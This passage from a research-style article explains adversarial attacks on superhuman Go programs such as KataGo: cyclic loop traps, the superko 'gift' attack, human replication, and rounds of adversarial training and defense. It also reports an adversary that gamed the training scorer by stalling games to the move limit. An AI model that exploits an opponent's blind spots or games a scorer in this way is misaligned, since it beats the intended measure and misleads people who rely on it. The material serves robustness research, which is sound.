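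The method also worked against Leela Zero, another open-source program. Pelrine beat it at 100,000 visits per move and won six of nine games at 4,096 visits. *Adversarial policies in Go* adds that Pelrine later learned a newer form of the attack, which researchers had developed against a KataGo network trained on loops, and also beat KataGo with it.

The Financial Times was the first newspaper to report Pelrine's wins. The Go player RobertJasiek linked to its article on 18 February 2023 in the forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI* (2023). In VICE's *A Human Amateur Beat a Top Go-Playing AI Using a Simple Trick*, which credits the newspaper, Pelrine recalls that the bot did not notice the danger even when the encirclement was nearly complete. VICE describes the trick as making a large loop around the opponent's stones, but this covers only the outer ring. The attack works because the program's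 own stones form a loop too.

It is less clear how strong a player has to be. VICE writes that even intermediate players could exploit the weakness. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* describes the recipe as reliable for people with good basic Go skills, but says its readers probably couldn't do it themselves. A participant in RobertJasiek's thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI* mentions that a 5-kyu player, roughly an intermediate, had reported success two months earlier. That is a single self-reported case, and nobody seems to have systematically tested the method with players of different levels.

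Some readers of the LessWrong post also questioned whether a human had really beaten KataGo, since a computer had found the strategy. One commenter argued that the headline should mention the large amount of computing used to find it. The post's author compared Pelrine to a chess player who prepares with a computer and still gets credit for winning. Both have a point. Pelrine chose every move and adapted the plan to new positions, which takes skill at Go. But the games don't show that people would have discovered the attack without the adversary.

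People already knew about part of the problem. Wu recalls in RobertJasiek's thread that someone noticed the misjudgement of loops in about 2020 or 2021. Wang and colleagues did not know this when they trained the adversary, and they add that nobody knew the weakness could be exploited consistently. The adversary showed how to get KataGo into such positions repeatedly from an empty board.

### Other Go programs

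The researchers also ran the cyclic adversary against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo without training it further. It won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo. Leela Zero used up to 40,000 visits per move and ELF OpenGo used 80,000. At these settings, both programs won most of their games against the attacked KataGo network at 128 visits, roughly the level at which that network becomes superhuman.

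These rates are imprecise because there were so few wins. The 95% confidence intervals run from about 3% to 12% for Leela Zero and from 1% to 8% for ELF OpenGo, so the results don't establish which program is more vulnerable. Both rates are still high for such a weak opponent. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023) says that even the best human players would struggle to win 1% of their games against these programs.

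The test was also hard for the adversary because its search still predicted KataGo's moves while it was playing a different program. Wu had tried Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, another AlphaZero-style program, on individual positions with loops, and all three badly misjudged them, as KataGo did. In RobertJasiek's thread, Wu explains that each program tends to choose different moves, so leading each one into the trap may require a different order of moves. An adversary trained directly against Leela Zero would probably do much better than 6%.

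Pelrine's results fit this explanation. A person who understands the plan can adjust it when the opponent plays an unexpected move, and Pelrine won six of the nine games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits. The comparison with the adversary is rough, since Leela Zero searched about ten times as much in the adversary's games.

Other players have used cyclic attacks to beat Sai, ELF OpenGo and FineArt, a strong Chinese program. These wins were reported without measured win rates, so they show that the programs can lose to the attack but not how often. A member of the research team also pointed to a video in which FineArt and another Chinese program, Golaxy, misjudged prepared positions with loops. This is weaker evidence, because a player would still have to reach such a position in a real game.

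### How strong is the adversary?

The adversary plays ordinary Go at about the level of a beginner. Tony Wang, one of its creators and a novice at Go, beat it by 65.5 points as White and by 36.5 as Black. Wang beat the older pass adversary by more than 250 points with either colour.

The team then let the public play the cyclic adversary on KGS for a month. It played more than 2,300 games and finished with a rank of around 17 kyu, which is much better evidence of its strength than two games against one novice. In all these games, the adversary's search predicted moves as if every opponent were KataGo, which may have hurt its play. The researchers doubt that a better model of human players would have helped much, since the adversary did not even transfer well between different versions of KataGo.

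So a novice can beat the adversary, which beats KataGo, which is stronger than human professionals. No Elo ratings can fit this triangle.

The games against ELF OpenGo show how misleading a rating can be here. A win rate of 3.5% corresponds to an Elo gap of

$$400\log_{10}\frac{0.965}{0.035} \approx 576.$$

A weak amateur can beat the adversary, even though it wins 3.5% of its games against ELF OpenGo, which is stronger than any human. In a comment on the LessWrong post, a team member noted that a player with that win rate against the world's top-ranked human would be among the 250 best players in the world. Winning as often against ELF OpenGo would normally take at least that much skill.

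The same calculation gives very different ratings for different opponents. These figures use Wang and colleagues' estimates of 4,395 for ELF OpenGo and 4,500 for KataGo at 512 visits, which is a cautious figure for KataGo at 4,096:

| Opponents | Adversary's result | Strength this suggests |
|---|---:|---|
| KataGo, 4,096 visits | 97.3% wins | Elo above 5,100 |
| ELF OpenGo, 80,000 visits | 3.5% wins | Elo of about 3,800 |
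| Players on KGS | Rank of about 17 kyu | Beginner |

The first result would make the adversary the strongest player ever, and the second would put it close to the best human in the world. The 576-point gap is uncertain because there were few games against ELF OpenGo, and values from about 420 to 800 are plausible. More games would not solve the problem, because the Elo formula treats every win as evidence of general skill. The adversary's wins over these programs mostly measure how often it builds a loop and captures that loop before the program defends, which has little to do with how well it would play against anyone else.

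## Why does looking further ahead not prevent the loss?

KataGo's last chance to save a loop often comes fewer than ten moves before the capture. Although KataGo examines thousands of continuations per move, its search often misses the danger because the neural network guiding it evaluates loops incorrectly.

### How the search chooses what to examine

At each step of a visit, the search takes the move with the highest score under a rule known as PUCT. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, gives a rule that amounts to scoring each move $a$ as

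$$\bar V(a) + \alpha\,p(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+N(a)}.$$

$\bar V(a)$ is the average evaluation of the positions examined so far after move $a$, on a scale from roughly −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. As before, $p(a)$ is the policy head's probability for the move and $N(a)$ is its number of visits, and $N$ is the total number of visits for all the moves in that position. The constant $\alpha$, which is 1.1 in KataGo's original version, sets how much the search explores. On the opponent's turns, the search applies the same rule from the opponent's side.

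A move with no visits has no average yet. KataGo gives it the average of the current position minus a penalty of up to 0.2.

Suppose a loop is in danger and KataGo has only two possible moves. Move A takes some points elsewhere but loses the loop, while move S saves it. The policy head gives A a probability of 99.5% and S 0.5%. The value head wrongly rates the loop as safe, so the positions after A have an average value of 0.98, which corresponds to a 99% chance of winning. The positions after S average 0.90, because S seems to waste a turn on a group that is already safe.

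With these numbers, the search first tries S after about 1,700 visits. By 4,096 visits it has tried S three times, and the scores for the next visit are

$$\text{A: } 0.98 + 1.1 \times 0.995 \times \frac{64}{4094} \approx 0.997, \qquad \text{S: } 0.90 + 1.1 \times 0.005 \times \frac{64}{4} = 0.988.$$

So the next visit goes to A again. If the averages stayed the same, S would get fewer than 70 of the first million visits, and KataGo would play A.

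A better policy head would help a little. If it gave S a probability of 10%, S would get just over 70 of the first 4,096 visits, but A would still get far more. Correcting the evaluation would help much more. If the average for A fell to −0.9, the search would switch to S immediately.

That average falls only if the search finds the capture among the continuations of A, and the same network guides the search there. The network may also give the adversary's capturing moves low probabilities, and it can evaluate the resulting positions as wins for KataGo until just before the end. Averaging cancels out random errors, but these positions all contain the same loop, so their errors are mostly in the same direction. If 40 of the 4,093 visits to A reached the capture and returned −1, the average would fall only from 0.98 to 0.96. It would fall faster only once the search had found the capturing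 moves and started to favour them on the adversary's turns.

KataGo's training includes a partial remedy for a similar problem. In self-play, random noise in the move probabilities makes the search try some unexpected moves, but Wu noticed that a good move could get a bad first evaluation and then receive no further visits. KataGo therefore forces a minimum number of visits on any move it has tried from the current position:

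$$n_{\text{forced}}(a) = \sqrt{2\,p(a)\,N}.$$

For a move with a probability of 0.5%, this comes to about three visits out of 1,000. The rule also does not help with moves deeper in the tree, where the search has to find the capture.

### How much search could it take?

With unlimited search, KataGo would play perfectly. But Orseau and Munos (2024) prove in *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants* that the type of search it uses can take an extremely long time to recover from misleading early results.

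One example is a chain of $D$ decisions, where the player can stop and collect a reward or continue at each one. With $D = 20$, stopping immediately pays 0.95, stopping one step later pays 0.90, and so on down to zero. Continuing to the very end pays 1. Every step towards the best result except the last therefore lowers the reward for stopping.

For AlphaZero's selection rule with equal probabilities for both options, they show that the search needs at least

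$$2^{\,2^{\lfloor D-1-2\log_2(cD)\rfloor}}$$

visits to reach the final reward, where $c$ is the exploration constant multiplied by the move probability. With $D = 20$ and $c = 2$, the formula gives $2^{256}$, or more than $10^{77}$. (The paper prints an even larger number for this example, $10^{200}$, which doesn't follow from the formula.) Simply trying every sequence of 20 choices would take about a million attempts. The bound grows so quickly because each step back towards the start of the chain roughly squares the number of visits, apart from a constant factor.

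This is a worst case, and the proof assumes that the search keeps revisiting lines it has already finished. Nobody has shown that loops in Go work like this chain. Still, the theorem means that perfect play in the limit is very weak evidence of what a program can do with a practical amount of search.

### Win rates against deeper search

Wang and colleagues ran the cyclic adversary, always with 600 visits per move, against KataGo with increasing amounts of search. These results are for KataGo without the passing rule:

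| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

With only 50 games at each setting, the 95% confidence intervals are about 69% to 91% at a million visits and 58% to 84% at ten million. The fall from 97.3% is clear, but the difference between one million and ten million could be due to chance. To finish the games in a reasonable time, KataGo ran 10 search threads in parallel at a million visits and 1,024 at ten million. At a fixed number of visits, more threads tend to weaken play, so KataGo might have done better if it had made the ten million visits one after another.

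Larger searches would have taken even longer. Ten million visits already take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. ELF OpenGo used less than a hundredth as many visits when it beat top professionals.

More search makes KataGo win more often, but not necessarily because it understands loops better. Wang and colleagues point out that the adversary ignores KataGo's search when predicting its replies, so those predictions get worse as the search deepens. A KataGo that searches far more also differs from the opponents the adversary trained against. And KataGo might form fewer loops when it searches more. Wang and colleagues compare this to a person who hates mushrooms and so is less likely to eat a poisonous one, even if they are bad at telling which ones are poisonous.

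The adversary lost some games because it predicted KataGo's moves poorly. It lost nine of the 50 games at a million visits, but Pelrine found that in five of these it had trapped a loop and reached a winning position before making a mistake. KataGo therefore got into a lost position in at least 46 of the 50 games. In all five cases, the adversary found the right move when its search simulated KataGo's search. Ten simulated visits were enough in two of the positions, and the hardest needed between 10,000 and 100,000.

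### Tests on single positions

Wang and colleagues tested individual positions to separate KataGo's judgement from the adversary's mistakes. They started with ten games that KataGo had lost at 1,600 visits per move to an older version of the cyclic adversary, which had trained against KataGo at no more than 256 visits. In each game, Pelrine found the last position that KataGo could still have won, choosing positions where the right and wrong moves were clear. KataGo then searched each position again with more visits.

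They ran the same test on six other positions from games at 1,600 visits, in which the capture came only three moves after the decisive mistake:

| Visits | Right move in the ten positions | Right move in the six three-move traps |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,600 | 0 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 0 |
| 50,000 | 5 | 2 |
| 100,000 | 5 | 2 |
| 250,000 | 7 | 4 |
| 500,000 | 8 | 5 |

KataGo left two of the ten positions unsolved. In one, it still chose a losing move at 500,000 visits. In the other, it chose an inconclusive move that only postponed the decision. KataGo failed to solve the remaining three-move trap at a million visits but solved it at 2.5 million.

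A search with a million visits can miss a trap only three moves deep. With 200 legal moves per turn, there are eight million sequences of three moves, so the search can't try them all. It relies on the network to select which moves to explore, and in these positions the network selects poorly.

These tests support the view that search improves KataGo's judgement of loops, since the adversary could no longer influence the result. But they came from a fairly weak version of the attack. Wang and colleagues also took five positions from games that the fully trained adversary had won against KataGo at a million visits. They again went back to KataGo's last chance to win and gave it a billion visits, but it chose a losing move in all five.

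At the speed mentioned above, a billion visits would take more than four days for a single move. The five positions are a small sample of hard cases, because KataGo had already failed in all of these games at a million visits. They show that KataGo can't avoid some of these traps with any practical amount of search, but we can't use them to estimate how often a billion visits would fail in general.

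### Traps that close later

The fully trained adversary seems to have adapted to deeper search by making its captures unavoidable earlier. Wang and colleagues sampled 25 of its wins against KataGo at ten million visits and 25 wins by the older adversary against KataGo at 1,600 visits. For each game, they counted the moves from KataGo's last chance to win until the fastest possible capture, including any delaying moves that KataGo played.

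The traps took an average of 6.4 moves to close in the games with less search and 8.4 in the games with more (p = 0.014). No trap in the ten-million-visit games closed in fewer than five moves. Pelrine also thought the positions in these games looked more complicated. Each extra move multiplies the number of possible continuations.

Some of this difference probably comes from looking only at the adversary's wins. Deeper search catches short traps, so the traps that still work will be longer on average even if the adversary hasn't changed its play. Wang and colleagues think this effect must be small because the adversary won about three quarters of its games at ten million visits, but it may not be. Six of the 25 traps in the games with less search were three moves long, and leaving them out would raise the average length from 6.4 to 7.4 moves. This effect could therefore explain about half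 the difference. The rest fits with the adversary's later training, in which it had to beat opponents using up to 131,072 visits.

### Measuring what extra search is worth

Tseng and colleagues propose measuring inference-compute robustness, the rate at which a program's win rate against an adversary rises as the program gets more computation per move. For a set of possible adversaries, they use the slowest rate.

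The baseline for judging whether a rise is slow is the program's improvement against a copy of itself. The copy keeps a fixed search budget, 512 visits in the experiments, while the program gets more and more. If the program's results improve much more slowly against an adversary than against the copy, it lacks this kind of robustness.

A rough comparison suggests that extra search helps the original KataGo much less against the cyclic adversary than against a copy of itself. Wang and colleagues estimate that going from 1,600 to 80,000 visits adds 834 Elo points, or about 490 for every tenfold increase. At that rate, a program with ten times as many visits as its copy would win about 94% of their games. Against the cyclic adversary, going from 4,096 visits to ten million raised KataGo's share of wins from 2.7% to 28%, a gain of about 460 Elo points, or 135 per tenfold increase. Because few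 games were played at ten million visits, that last figure could be roughly 100 to 170. The figure of 490 comes from an older network at lower visit counts and might not hold all the way to ten million, but the gap between the two rates is large.

Tseng and colleagues found the same problem in newer programs with defenses against these attacks. Each program needed more search to beat its strongest adversary than to beat a fixed copy of itself. Other attacks weakened much faster as search increased. One adversary won 81% of its games against a defended program at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. The gift attack, which doesn't use loops, also weakens with more search.

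Extra search therefore helps when the trap is shallow, and it also makes the cyclic attack less reliable. But the adversary learns to build deeper traps once, during training, while KataGo has to search deeper on every move of every game. At ten million visits, KataGo searched more than 16,000 times as many positions per move as the adversary and still lost most of the games. A network that judged loops correctly would need far less search to find the saving move.

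## Does training against the attacks protect the program from new ones?

The most direct way to improve a network's judgement of loops is to train it on more of them. David Wu started this in December 2022, and within months KataGo was beating the original cyclic adversary almost every time. Researchers then trained new adversaries that beat the improved networks, mostly with other versions of the cyclic attack. They also tried a more systematic defense in which they trained a victim and an adversary in turn for nine rounds, but new attacks beat the resulting victim too.

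### Adding loops to self-play

Wu's method, positional adversarial training, starts a small share of self-play games from positions taken from known attacks, and KataGo plays both sides from there. Tseng and colleagues write that KataGo already used custom starting positions for other rare situations in about 14% of its self-play games. Some of these positions come from the Flying Dagger, a difficult opening sequence in the corner. Early versions of KataGo misplayed it, and adding positions by hand eventually fixed the problem.

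For the loops, Wu spent several hours choosing positions from the cyclic adversary's games. According to Wang and colleagues, the set included versions of the same group with different numbers of liberties or eyes, presumably so that the network wouldn't learn to treat every loop as dead. At first, about 0.08% of self-play games started from these positions. The share grew to a few tenths of a percent as players online found other kinds of loops that KataGo misjudged.

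Even this small share had a large effect. Two months in, KataGo's developer commented on the LessWrong post *Go has been un-solved* that the network's move probabilities and evaluations had changed dramatically in many positions with loops and were still improving. In tests by Wang and colleagues, the last network from before the change lost all 50 of its games against the cyclic adversary at 200 visits. The network from May 2023 lost 118 of 2,000 games (5.9%) without search, and none of 400 at 1,600 visits.

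Wang and colleagues then trained the old adversary against the defended networks for another 1,155 GPU-days, about half as much as its original training. It recovered to win 47% of 400 games against the May 2023 network at 4,096 visits, and seven of 40 (17.5%) at 100,000 visits. It still won by capturing loops, though in the sample game the loop was in the middle of one side instead of a corner. Its results were still improving when a conference deadline ended the training.

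The defense did make the attack harder, since each gain in win rate took more computing than it had against undefended networks. The adversary's win rate against the original KataGo at 4,096 visits also fell from 97.3% to 56%. What it had learned against the May 2023 network was different enough to make it worse against the older one.

### The gift attack

Tseng and colleagues next attacked the strongest KataGo network from December 2023. By their estimate, it had received 3.3 times as much training with the added positions as the May network. To encourage a new kind of attack, they started from an early version of the cyclic adversary, saved before it had settled on loops. After about 1,700 more GPU-days, this adversary won 91% of its games against KataGo at 512 visits, a setting well into the superhuman range. Training it used 6% as much computing as training KataGo.

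This adversary, which doesn't need a loop, gets KataGo to give away two stones for nothing in a place where the rules then forbid KataGo from taking one back. Go players call this kind of exchange "sending two, returning one".

A corner position shows how it works, with KataGo playing White. Black's stones at A2 and B2 belong to a large group that has one eye elsewhere and needs another in the corner to live. White has a stone at B1 and safe stones at C2, D1 and D2, while A1 and C1 are empty. With correct play, Black can't get the second eye. If Black plays A1, for example, White connects at C1. But suppose White moves first and plays A1:

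1. White's stones at A1 and B1 now form a group whose only liberty is C1.
2. Black plays C1 and captures both stones. The new black stone has only one liberty itself, at B1.
3. White wants to play B1 and capture it. This would leave a white stone at B1 and empty points at A1 and C1, exactly as before White played A1. Positional superko forbids the move because it repeats an earlier board.
4. White has to play somewhere else, and Black plays B1. The point at A1 is now an eye, and the whole black group lives.

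Situational superko would allow White to recapture, because the same stones would be on the board but it would now be Black's turn instead of White's. White would still gain nothing from the exchange and would have used up a turn. KataGo's move is therefore pointless under either rule, but under positional superko it is disastrous because White cannot recapture.

White can escape only by making a serious threat elsewhere that Black answers. The board has then changed, so recapturing at B1 no longer repeats an earlier position. An attacker therefore has to play solidly and leave White few threats.

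The web page *Positional adversarial training* describes a game in which the adversary did this twice. By move 24, KataGo, playing White, estimated its chance of winning at 98%. The adversary later played stones inside KataGo's territory that KataGo should eventually have captured. From move 206, KataGo repeatedly offered two stones, which did no harm at first. At move 263, the adversary made an eye at the top, so one more gift there would save its group. KataGo made that gift at move 344. The adversary captured the two stones, and completed its second eye at move 347. KataGo still seemed to be ahead, but it made the same mistake on the left side at move 366 and lost by 10.5 points.

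KataGo had trained with superko rules, and its network even receives an input that marks the moves they forbid. Wu, KataGo's developer, tested older networks and found that they misjudged the gift positions too, so the loop positions added to training had not caused this mistake. In a comment on the LessWrong post *Beyond the Board*, Wu describes the gift as a blind spot only two or three moves deep, which is why search corrects it more easily than it corrects mistakes about loops.

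Finding this attack took some manual work. Partway through training, the adversary learned to drag out games with long ko fights until they reached the 900-move limit, at which point the training program scored the unfinished board. This happened in 59% of games. Tseng and colleagues started counting such games as losses for the adversary, which reduced the share to 22%. They then penalized these games more heavily than any normal loss, and the stalling stopped.

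### More loops, and another patch

Loops still worked against the December 2023 network. Tseng and colleagues took the adversary that had beaten the May network and trained it for another 1,098 GPU-days, regularly replacing its opponent with KataGo's newest version. The resulting "continuous adversary" won 65% of its games at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536.

The continuous adversary built almost the same shape inside the loop every time, while the original adversary's shapes varied much more. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the defense removed some of KataGo's weaknesses, so the adversary had to specialise in one that was left.

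In February 2024, Wu added positions from both new attacks to KataGo's training. By May, the gift adversary's win rate at 512 visits had dropped from 91% to 0% (no wins in 200 games), and the continuous adversary's at 4,096 visits had dropped from 65% to 3%. KataGo also learned to resist these attacks faster than it had the original one.

Tseng and colleagues then trained another cyclic adversary against the May 2024 network. They called it the big adversary because it builds larger, elongated loops. It won 75% of its games against the network at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536, although it had trained against at most 1,024 visits. Its win rate was still rising when they stopped training to save compute.

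| KataGo network | Adversary | KataGo's visits | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| May 2023 | Original cyclic | 1 | 5.9% |
| May 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 47% |
| May 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| December 2023 | Continuous | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | Continuous | 65,536 | 27% |
| May 2024 | Gift | 512 | 0% |
| May 2024 | Continuous | 4,096 | 3% |
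| May 2024 | Big | 4,096 | 75% |
| May 2024 | Big | 65,536 | 56% |

The big adversary started from the same adversary as the continuous one but needed only 293 further GPU-days of training, about a quarter as many as the continuous adversary. It also did better against the older December network at 65,536 visits, winning 35% of games to the continuous adversary's 27%, so the difference in training doesn't show that the new positions had made KataGo easier to attack. Tseng and colleagues think the continuous adversary learned slowly because it trained against a long series of opponents and happened to settle on a shape that was hard to improve.

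In the comment on *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer gives a likely reason why each patch leaves room for another attack. Fights over loops can differ in many ways, such as the size of the loop, whether it has an eye, whether the group inside is alive, and how many liberties each group has. An adversary that has found one or two combinations that work gains little by finding more, so training KataGo on positions from the adversary's games covers those combinations but misses many others.

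These results may not hold for newer versions of KataGo. In May 2024, KataGo's public training site announced the first of a series of larger networks, which were expected to be by far the strongest per visit. Outside contributors trained two more strong networks, released in March and April 2026, and the April network now also generates self-play games. Tseng and colleagues did not test the larger series because their software would have needed extra work to support it. There seems to be no published test of these attacks on the larger networks.

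### Nine rounds of attack and defense

Wu only added positions after somebody else had found an attack, and Wu's main goal was still a program that plays ordinary Go well. Tseng and colleagues wanted to know how far a defender could get by searching for attacks itself and giving them more weight in training. They used iterated adversarial training, which alternates between two steps:

1. Train the victim against the latest adversary until its win rate stops improving.
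2. Freeze the victim and train the adversary to beat it.

The researchers started with the original KataGo and the original cyclic adversary, and repeated the process nine times. The victim played 18% of its training games against the frozen adversary and the rest against itself. It learned only from its own moves, so a self-play game gave it twice as much data as a game against the adversary, and the adversary games supplied about 10% of the data. In earlier trials, a larger share had often weakened the victim's ordinary play, while a share of 5% or less had made it learn the defense more slowly.

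This approach doesn't need an expert to choose positions, but it takes more games because each one must be played from the start to reach the dangerous position. The victim's training data also included the games from all earlier rounds, which probably helped it keep its ability to beat the older adversaries.

In each round of defense, the victim soon beat the adversary it was training against in more than 95% of games at 256 visits, and it continued to beat earlier adversaries. But its win rate rarely reached 100%. In the first round, it levelled off after 14 GPU-days. Tseng and colleagues trained the victim for another 47 GPU-days but could not eliminate the remaining losses.

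Finding new attacks was much slower. In rounds five to eight, the researchers moved on before the adversary had trained against a victim using more than 64 visits. They doubt that training the victim against such weak adversaries helped much.

The last adversary trained for longer than the others, and it won 59% of its games against the final victim at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. It also beat all the earlier victims, even at high visit counts. Some of those had seemed harder to beat than the final one, probably because the adversaries trained against them had got stuck.

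All nine adversaries attacked loops, but they built the loops differently. One put a very large group inside the loop, and others used small groups with kos. Some first claimed territory, then let the victim break into it and cut off the stones that would end up inside the loop. The last adversary preferred a small diamond of four stones around an empty point. Tseng and colleagues say these differences matter little to human players, because anyone who knows how to beat one version can almost certainly beat them all. The victim, however, had to learn to deal with new versions as they came up.

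The training did help against some attacks that the victim had never faced. The continuous adversary, which had trained only against KataGo's official networks, won 5% of its games against the final victim. Resistance to that attack improved over the first four rounds and then levelled off. The last adversary also won 36% of its games against the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits, although it had not trained against that network.

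The defense made the program somewhat weaker at ordinary Go. At 4,096 visits, the final victim is about 107 Elo points weaker than the original KataGo and lost 66% of its games against it. The final victim is still far above human level.

### Attackers starting afresh

An outside attacker would not normally have copies of all the earlier victims and adversaries, so Tseng and colleagues trained another adversary that played only against the final victim. It began from the same early starting point as the gift adversary. They called it the atari adversary because it leaves many of its own stones in atari.

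The adversary wins by exploiting a shape called a bamboo joint, in which two pairs of stones face each other across two empty points. If the opponent plays on one of these points, the owner can play on the other to keep the stones connected, so strong players often use the shape. The adversary gets the victim to build a large loop that includes several bamboo joints, and spends a long time surrounding it. It then threatens to cut through a joint. The victim connects, which uses up one of the loop's last liberties, and the adversary captures the whole loop. *Iterated adversarial training*, a page on the researchers' website, describes a game in which the victim connected at moves 218 and 220, made the fatal mistake at move 222, and lost the loop one move later. The victim could have saved the loop by capturing one of the many stones in atari.

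The atari adversary used only 5% as much computing as the final victim. It won 81% of its games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096 visits.

A fourth cyclic attack, the stall adversary, gave almost the same results. The researchers started from the finished cyclic adversary, which had already learned to attack loops, and trained it for only 211 more GPU-days. The stall adversary won 91% of its games at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096. It usually passes for its first few moves, and nobody is sure whether or why this helps. When it passes as Black, White could pass too and win immediately by komi, but one of KataGo's default settings prevents this. Changing the setting defeats the adversary when it plays Black. Tseng and colleagues expect that they would have found a different cyclic attack if they had trained with the other setting.

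These adversaries search slightly more than the victim, using 600 visits to its 512, but this doesn't explain their wins. Their network is much smaller, and only about half their visits use the victim's larger one. When Tseng and colleagues reduced the gift, atari and stall adversaries to 64 visits, the adversaries still won between 55% and 91% of their games against victims with 512. Without any search, they won between 13% and 29%.

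The benefit of the defense depends heavily on how much the victim searches. At 256 visits, the atari adversary won more than 60% of its games against the final victim after 500 GPU-days, sooner than the original cyclic adversary reached that rate against the original KataGo. At 4,096 visits, the atari adversary won only 4% of its games against the final victim after about 1,400 GPU-days, while the original adversary won 94% against KataGo with the passing rule after about 1,200.

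More training might have changed this. The atari adversary had stopped improving, but the original cyclic adversary also went through a long stretch of little progress before it learned to beat deeper search. The last adversary from the nine rounds shows that the final victim still had weaknesses at high visit counts, even though the two fresh attacks didn't find them.

### Mistakes that a person would not make

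No defense can guarantee that a program will never lose, so Tseng and colleagues propose more modest standards. One is human robustness, which is meant to rule out failures that a person would easily avoid.

The test for it involves a hypothetical observer who knows everything about the game and can ask a person of ordinary skill to take over from the program for some moves. The program fails if there are moments when this person would consistently and deliberately do much better. Because the observer chooses when to ask, the person doesn't need to be stronger than the program overall or guess where it will go wrong. The person can't see what happens next, because that would make the right move too easy to find.

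The word "deliberately" excludes habits that stop an attack only by luck. Some beginners hurry to capture stones that are already dead, which usually wastes moves but sometimes stops an attack. They would lose this protection as they improved.

The standard also applies only to a particular set of opponents. Without this limit, every program would fail, because someone could invent an unbeatable opponent that resigns whenever it detects a human move. In the Go experiments, the set contains opponents that someone could train with a reasonable amount of computing and access to the victim's network outputs.

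None of the defended programs comes close to meeting this standard. Against the cyclic attacks by the continuous, big and last iterated adversaries, an amateur could capture the group inside the loop, which has few liberties and no good way to defend itself. An amateur facing the gift attack would not give away the stones. Tseng and colleagues estimate that an amateur would make the right decisions almost every time. These moves are simple, although the test somewhat favors the person because being asked to take over hints that something is wrong.

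People can also carry out some of the attacks against the defended networks. Pelrine studied the new adversaries' games and then tried to beat the December 2023 network without a computer's help:

| Attack | KataGo's visits | Result |
|---|---:|---|
| Gift | 1 | Won |
| Gift | 256 and 512 | Several attempts, all failed |
| Continuous | 512 | Won after more than 20 attempts |
| Big | 4,096 | Won on the third attempt |

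Pelrine easily set up positions for the gift attack at 256 and 512 visits, but KataGo didn't make the gift. The attack seems to work only if KataGo rates the gift highly enough to play it but doesn't search that area long enough to find what follows. The adversary can achieve this at 512 visits, probably because it predicts more precisely than he does how KataGo will divide its search.

The continuous attack was hard for a different reason. Copying the loop and the shape inside it was not enough, because KataGo kept defending in time. In the game Pelrine won, the decisive threat was to cut off and capture part of KataGo's group, which was worth a lot of points in itself, and it also filled one of the loop's liberties. KataGo gave up the threatened stones and was still well ahead, but it then missed its last chance to save the loop. It also got the critical move wrong when it searched with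 4,096 visits.

The big attack was the easiest of the three for a person to use against KataGo with search. The main difficulty was making the inner group large without letting KataGo invade it or connect the loop to its other stones. Pelrine also gave the surrounding stones plenty of liberties, so KataGo would have to search further ahead to detect the danger.

These games show that a person can learn the new attacks, but one reported win for each is too few to estimate a reliable win rate. Pelrine didn't play the May 2024 network in these tests, so it is also unclear how well a person would do against it.

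### The cost of attack and defense

Tseng and colleagues also propose measuring how much computing it takes to train an adversary, which they call training-compute robustness. Let $\pi$ be a program with a fixed amount of computing per move, and let $T$ be a set of ways to train an adversary. The robustness of $\pi$ at level $p$ is

$$R_p(\pi)=\min_{t\in T}\{\,C(t) : \text{the adversary trained by } t \text{ beats } \pi \text{ in at least } 1-p \text{ of games}\,\},$$

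where $C(t)$ is the computing that training method $t$ uses. The adversary can't use more computing per move than $\pi$ does. At the 50% level, $R_p(\pi)$ is at most the cost of training $\pi$ itself, because any program wins half its games against a copy. Dividing by that cost gives a relative measure.

Nobody can try every training method, so an experiment gives only an upper bound. A successful attack proves that the cost is no higher than what the attacker spent, while a failed attack proves very little. These results for victims at 4,096 visits give upper bounds at the 50% level:

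| Victim | Adversary | GPU-days | Share of victim's training | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original KataGo with passing rule | Early version of original cyclic | 750 | 3.5% | 64.6% |
| May 2024 KataGo | Big | 3,671 | 9% | 75% |
| Final victim after nine rounds | Last iterated | 7,337 | 26% | 59% |

The shares use Tseng and colleagues' estimates of KataGo's training compute, so the first one is lower than Wang and colleagues' figure. The table suggests that defense raised the compute needed for a successful attack by about five to ten times. It may overstate the increase, because the later figures include the compute for all the earlier adversaries that the researchers built on, and a more direct route might take less. An attacker who already had the eighth adversary would have needed only about 1,005 GPU-days to train the ninth.

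Defending against a known attack takes much less compute than finding a new one. Over the nine rounds, training the victim took 282 GPU-days in total, and training the adversaries took 5,114, or 18 times as much. That ratio depends partly on choices the researchers made. It includes the last adversary, which no victim trained against, and without it the ratio is about 15. The researchers also estimate that a better series of opponents could have saved 420 GPU-days in the fourth round. Even with both adjustments, finding attacks would still have taken most of the compute.

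This means attacks take a lot of resources for the defender to produce too. A defender has to find as many weaknesses as possible before somebody else does, because an attacker needs only one. Tseng and colleagues conclude that attackers have the advantage for now. They suggest looking for faster ways to generate varied attacks, and for training methods that let a program learn more from each one.

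Wang and colleagues thought it plausible that much more adversarial training could eventually make exploiting KataGo take too much computing to be practical. Another 20 rounds, each using as much computing as the ninth, would together use about as much as training the original KataGo did, and nobody knows whether that would be enough.

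## Is the type of neural network to blame?

KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and Sai all lose to cyclic attacks, and all four use convolutional neural networks. FineArt and Golaxy are closed-source but probably use them too. David Wu suggested that this shared design might be the cause. As Tseng and colleagues describe it, a convolutional network may learn a local method for judging whether a group is alive that may fail on larger groups. They tested this explanation by training a Go program whose main network was a transformer, the design behind most language models.

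### Local and global networks

A convolutional network keeps a list of numbers for every point on the board and updates these lists layer by layer. The new numbers for a point depend only on the old numbers for that point and its close neighbours, usually a three-by-three square. Information therefore moves one point per layer. Go programs usually group the layers in pairs called residual blocks, and each block adds its input to its output.

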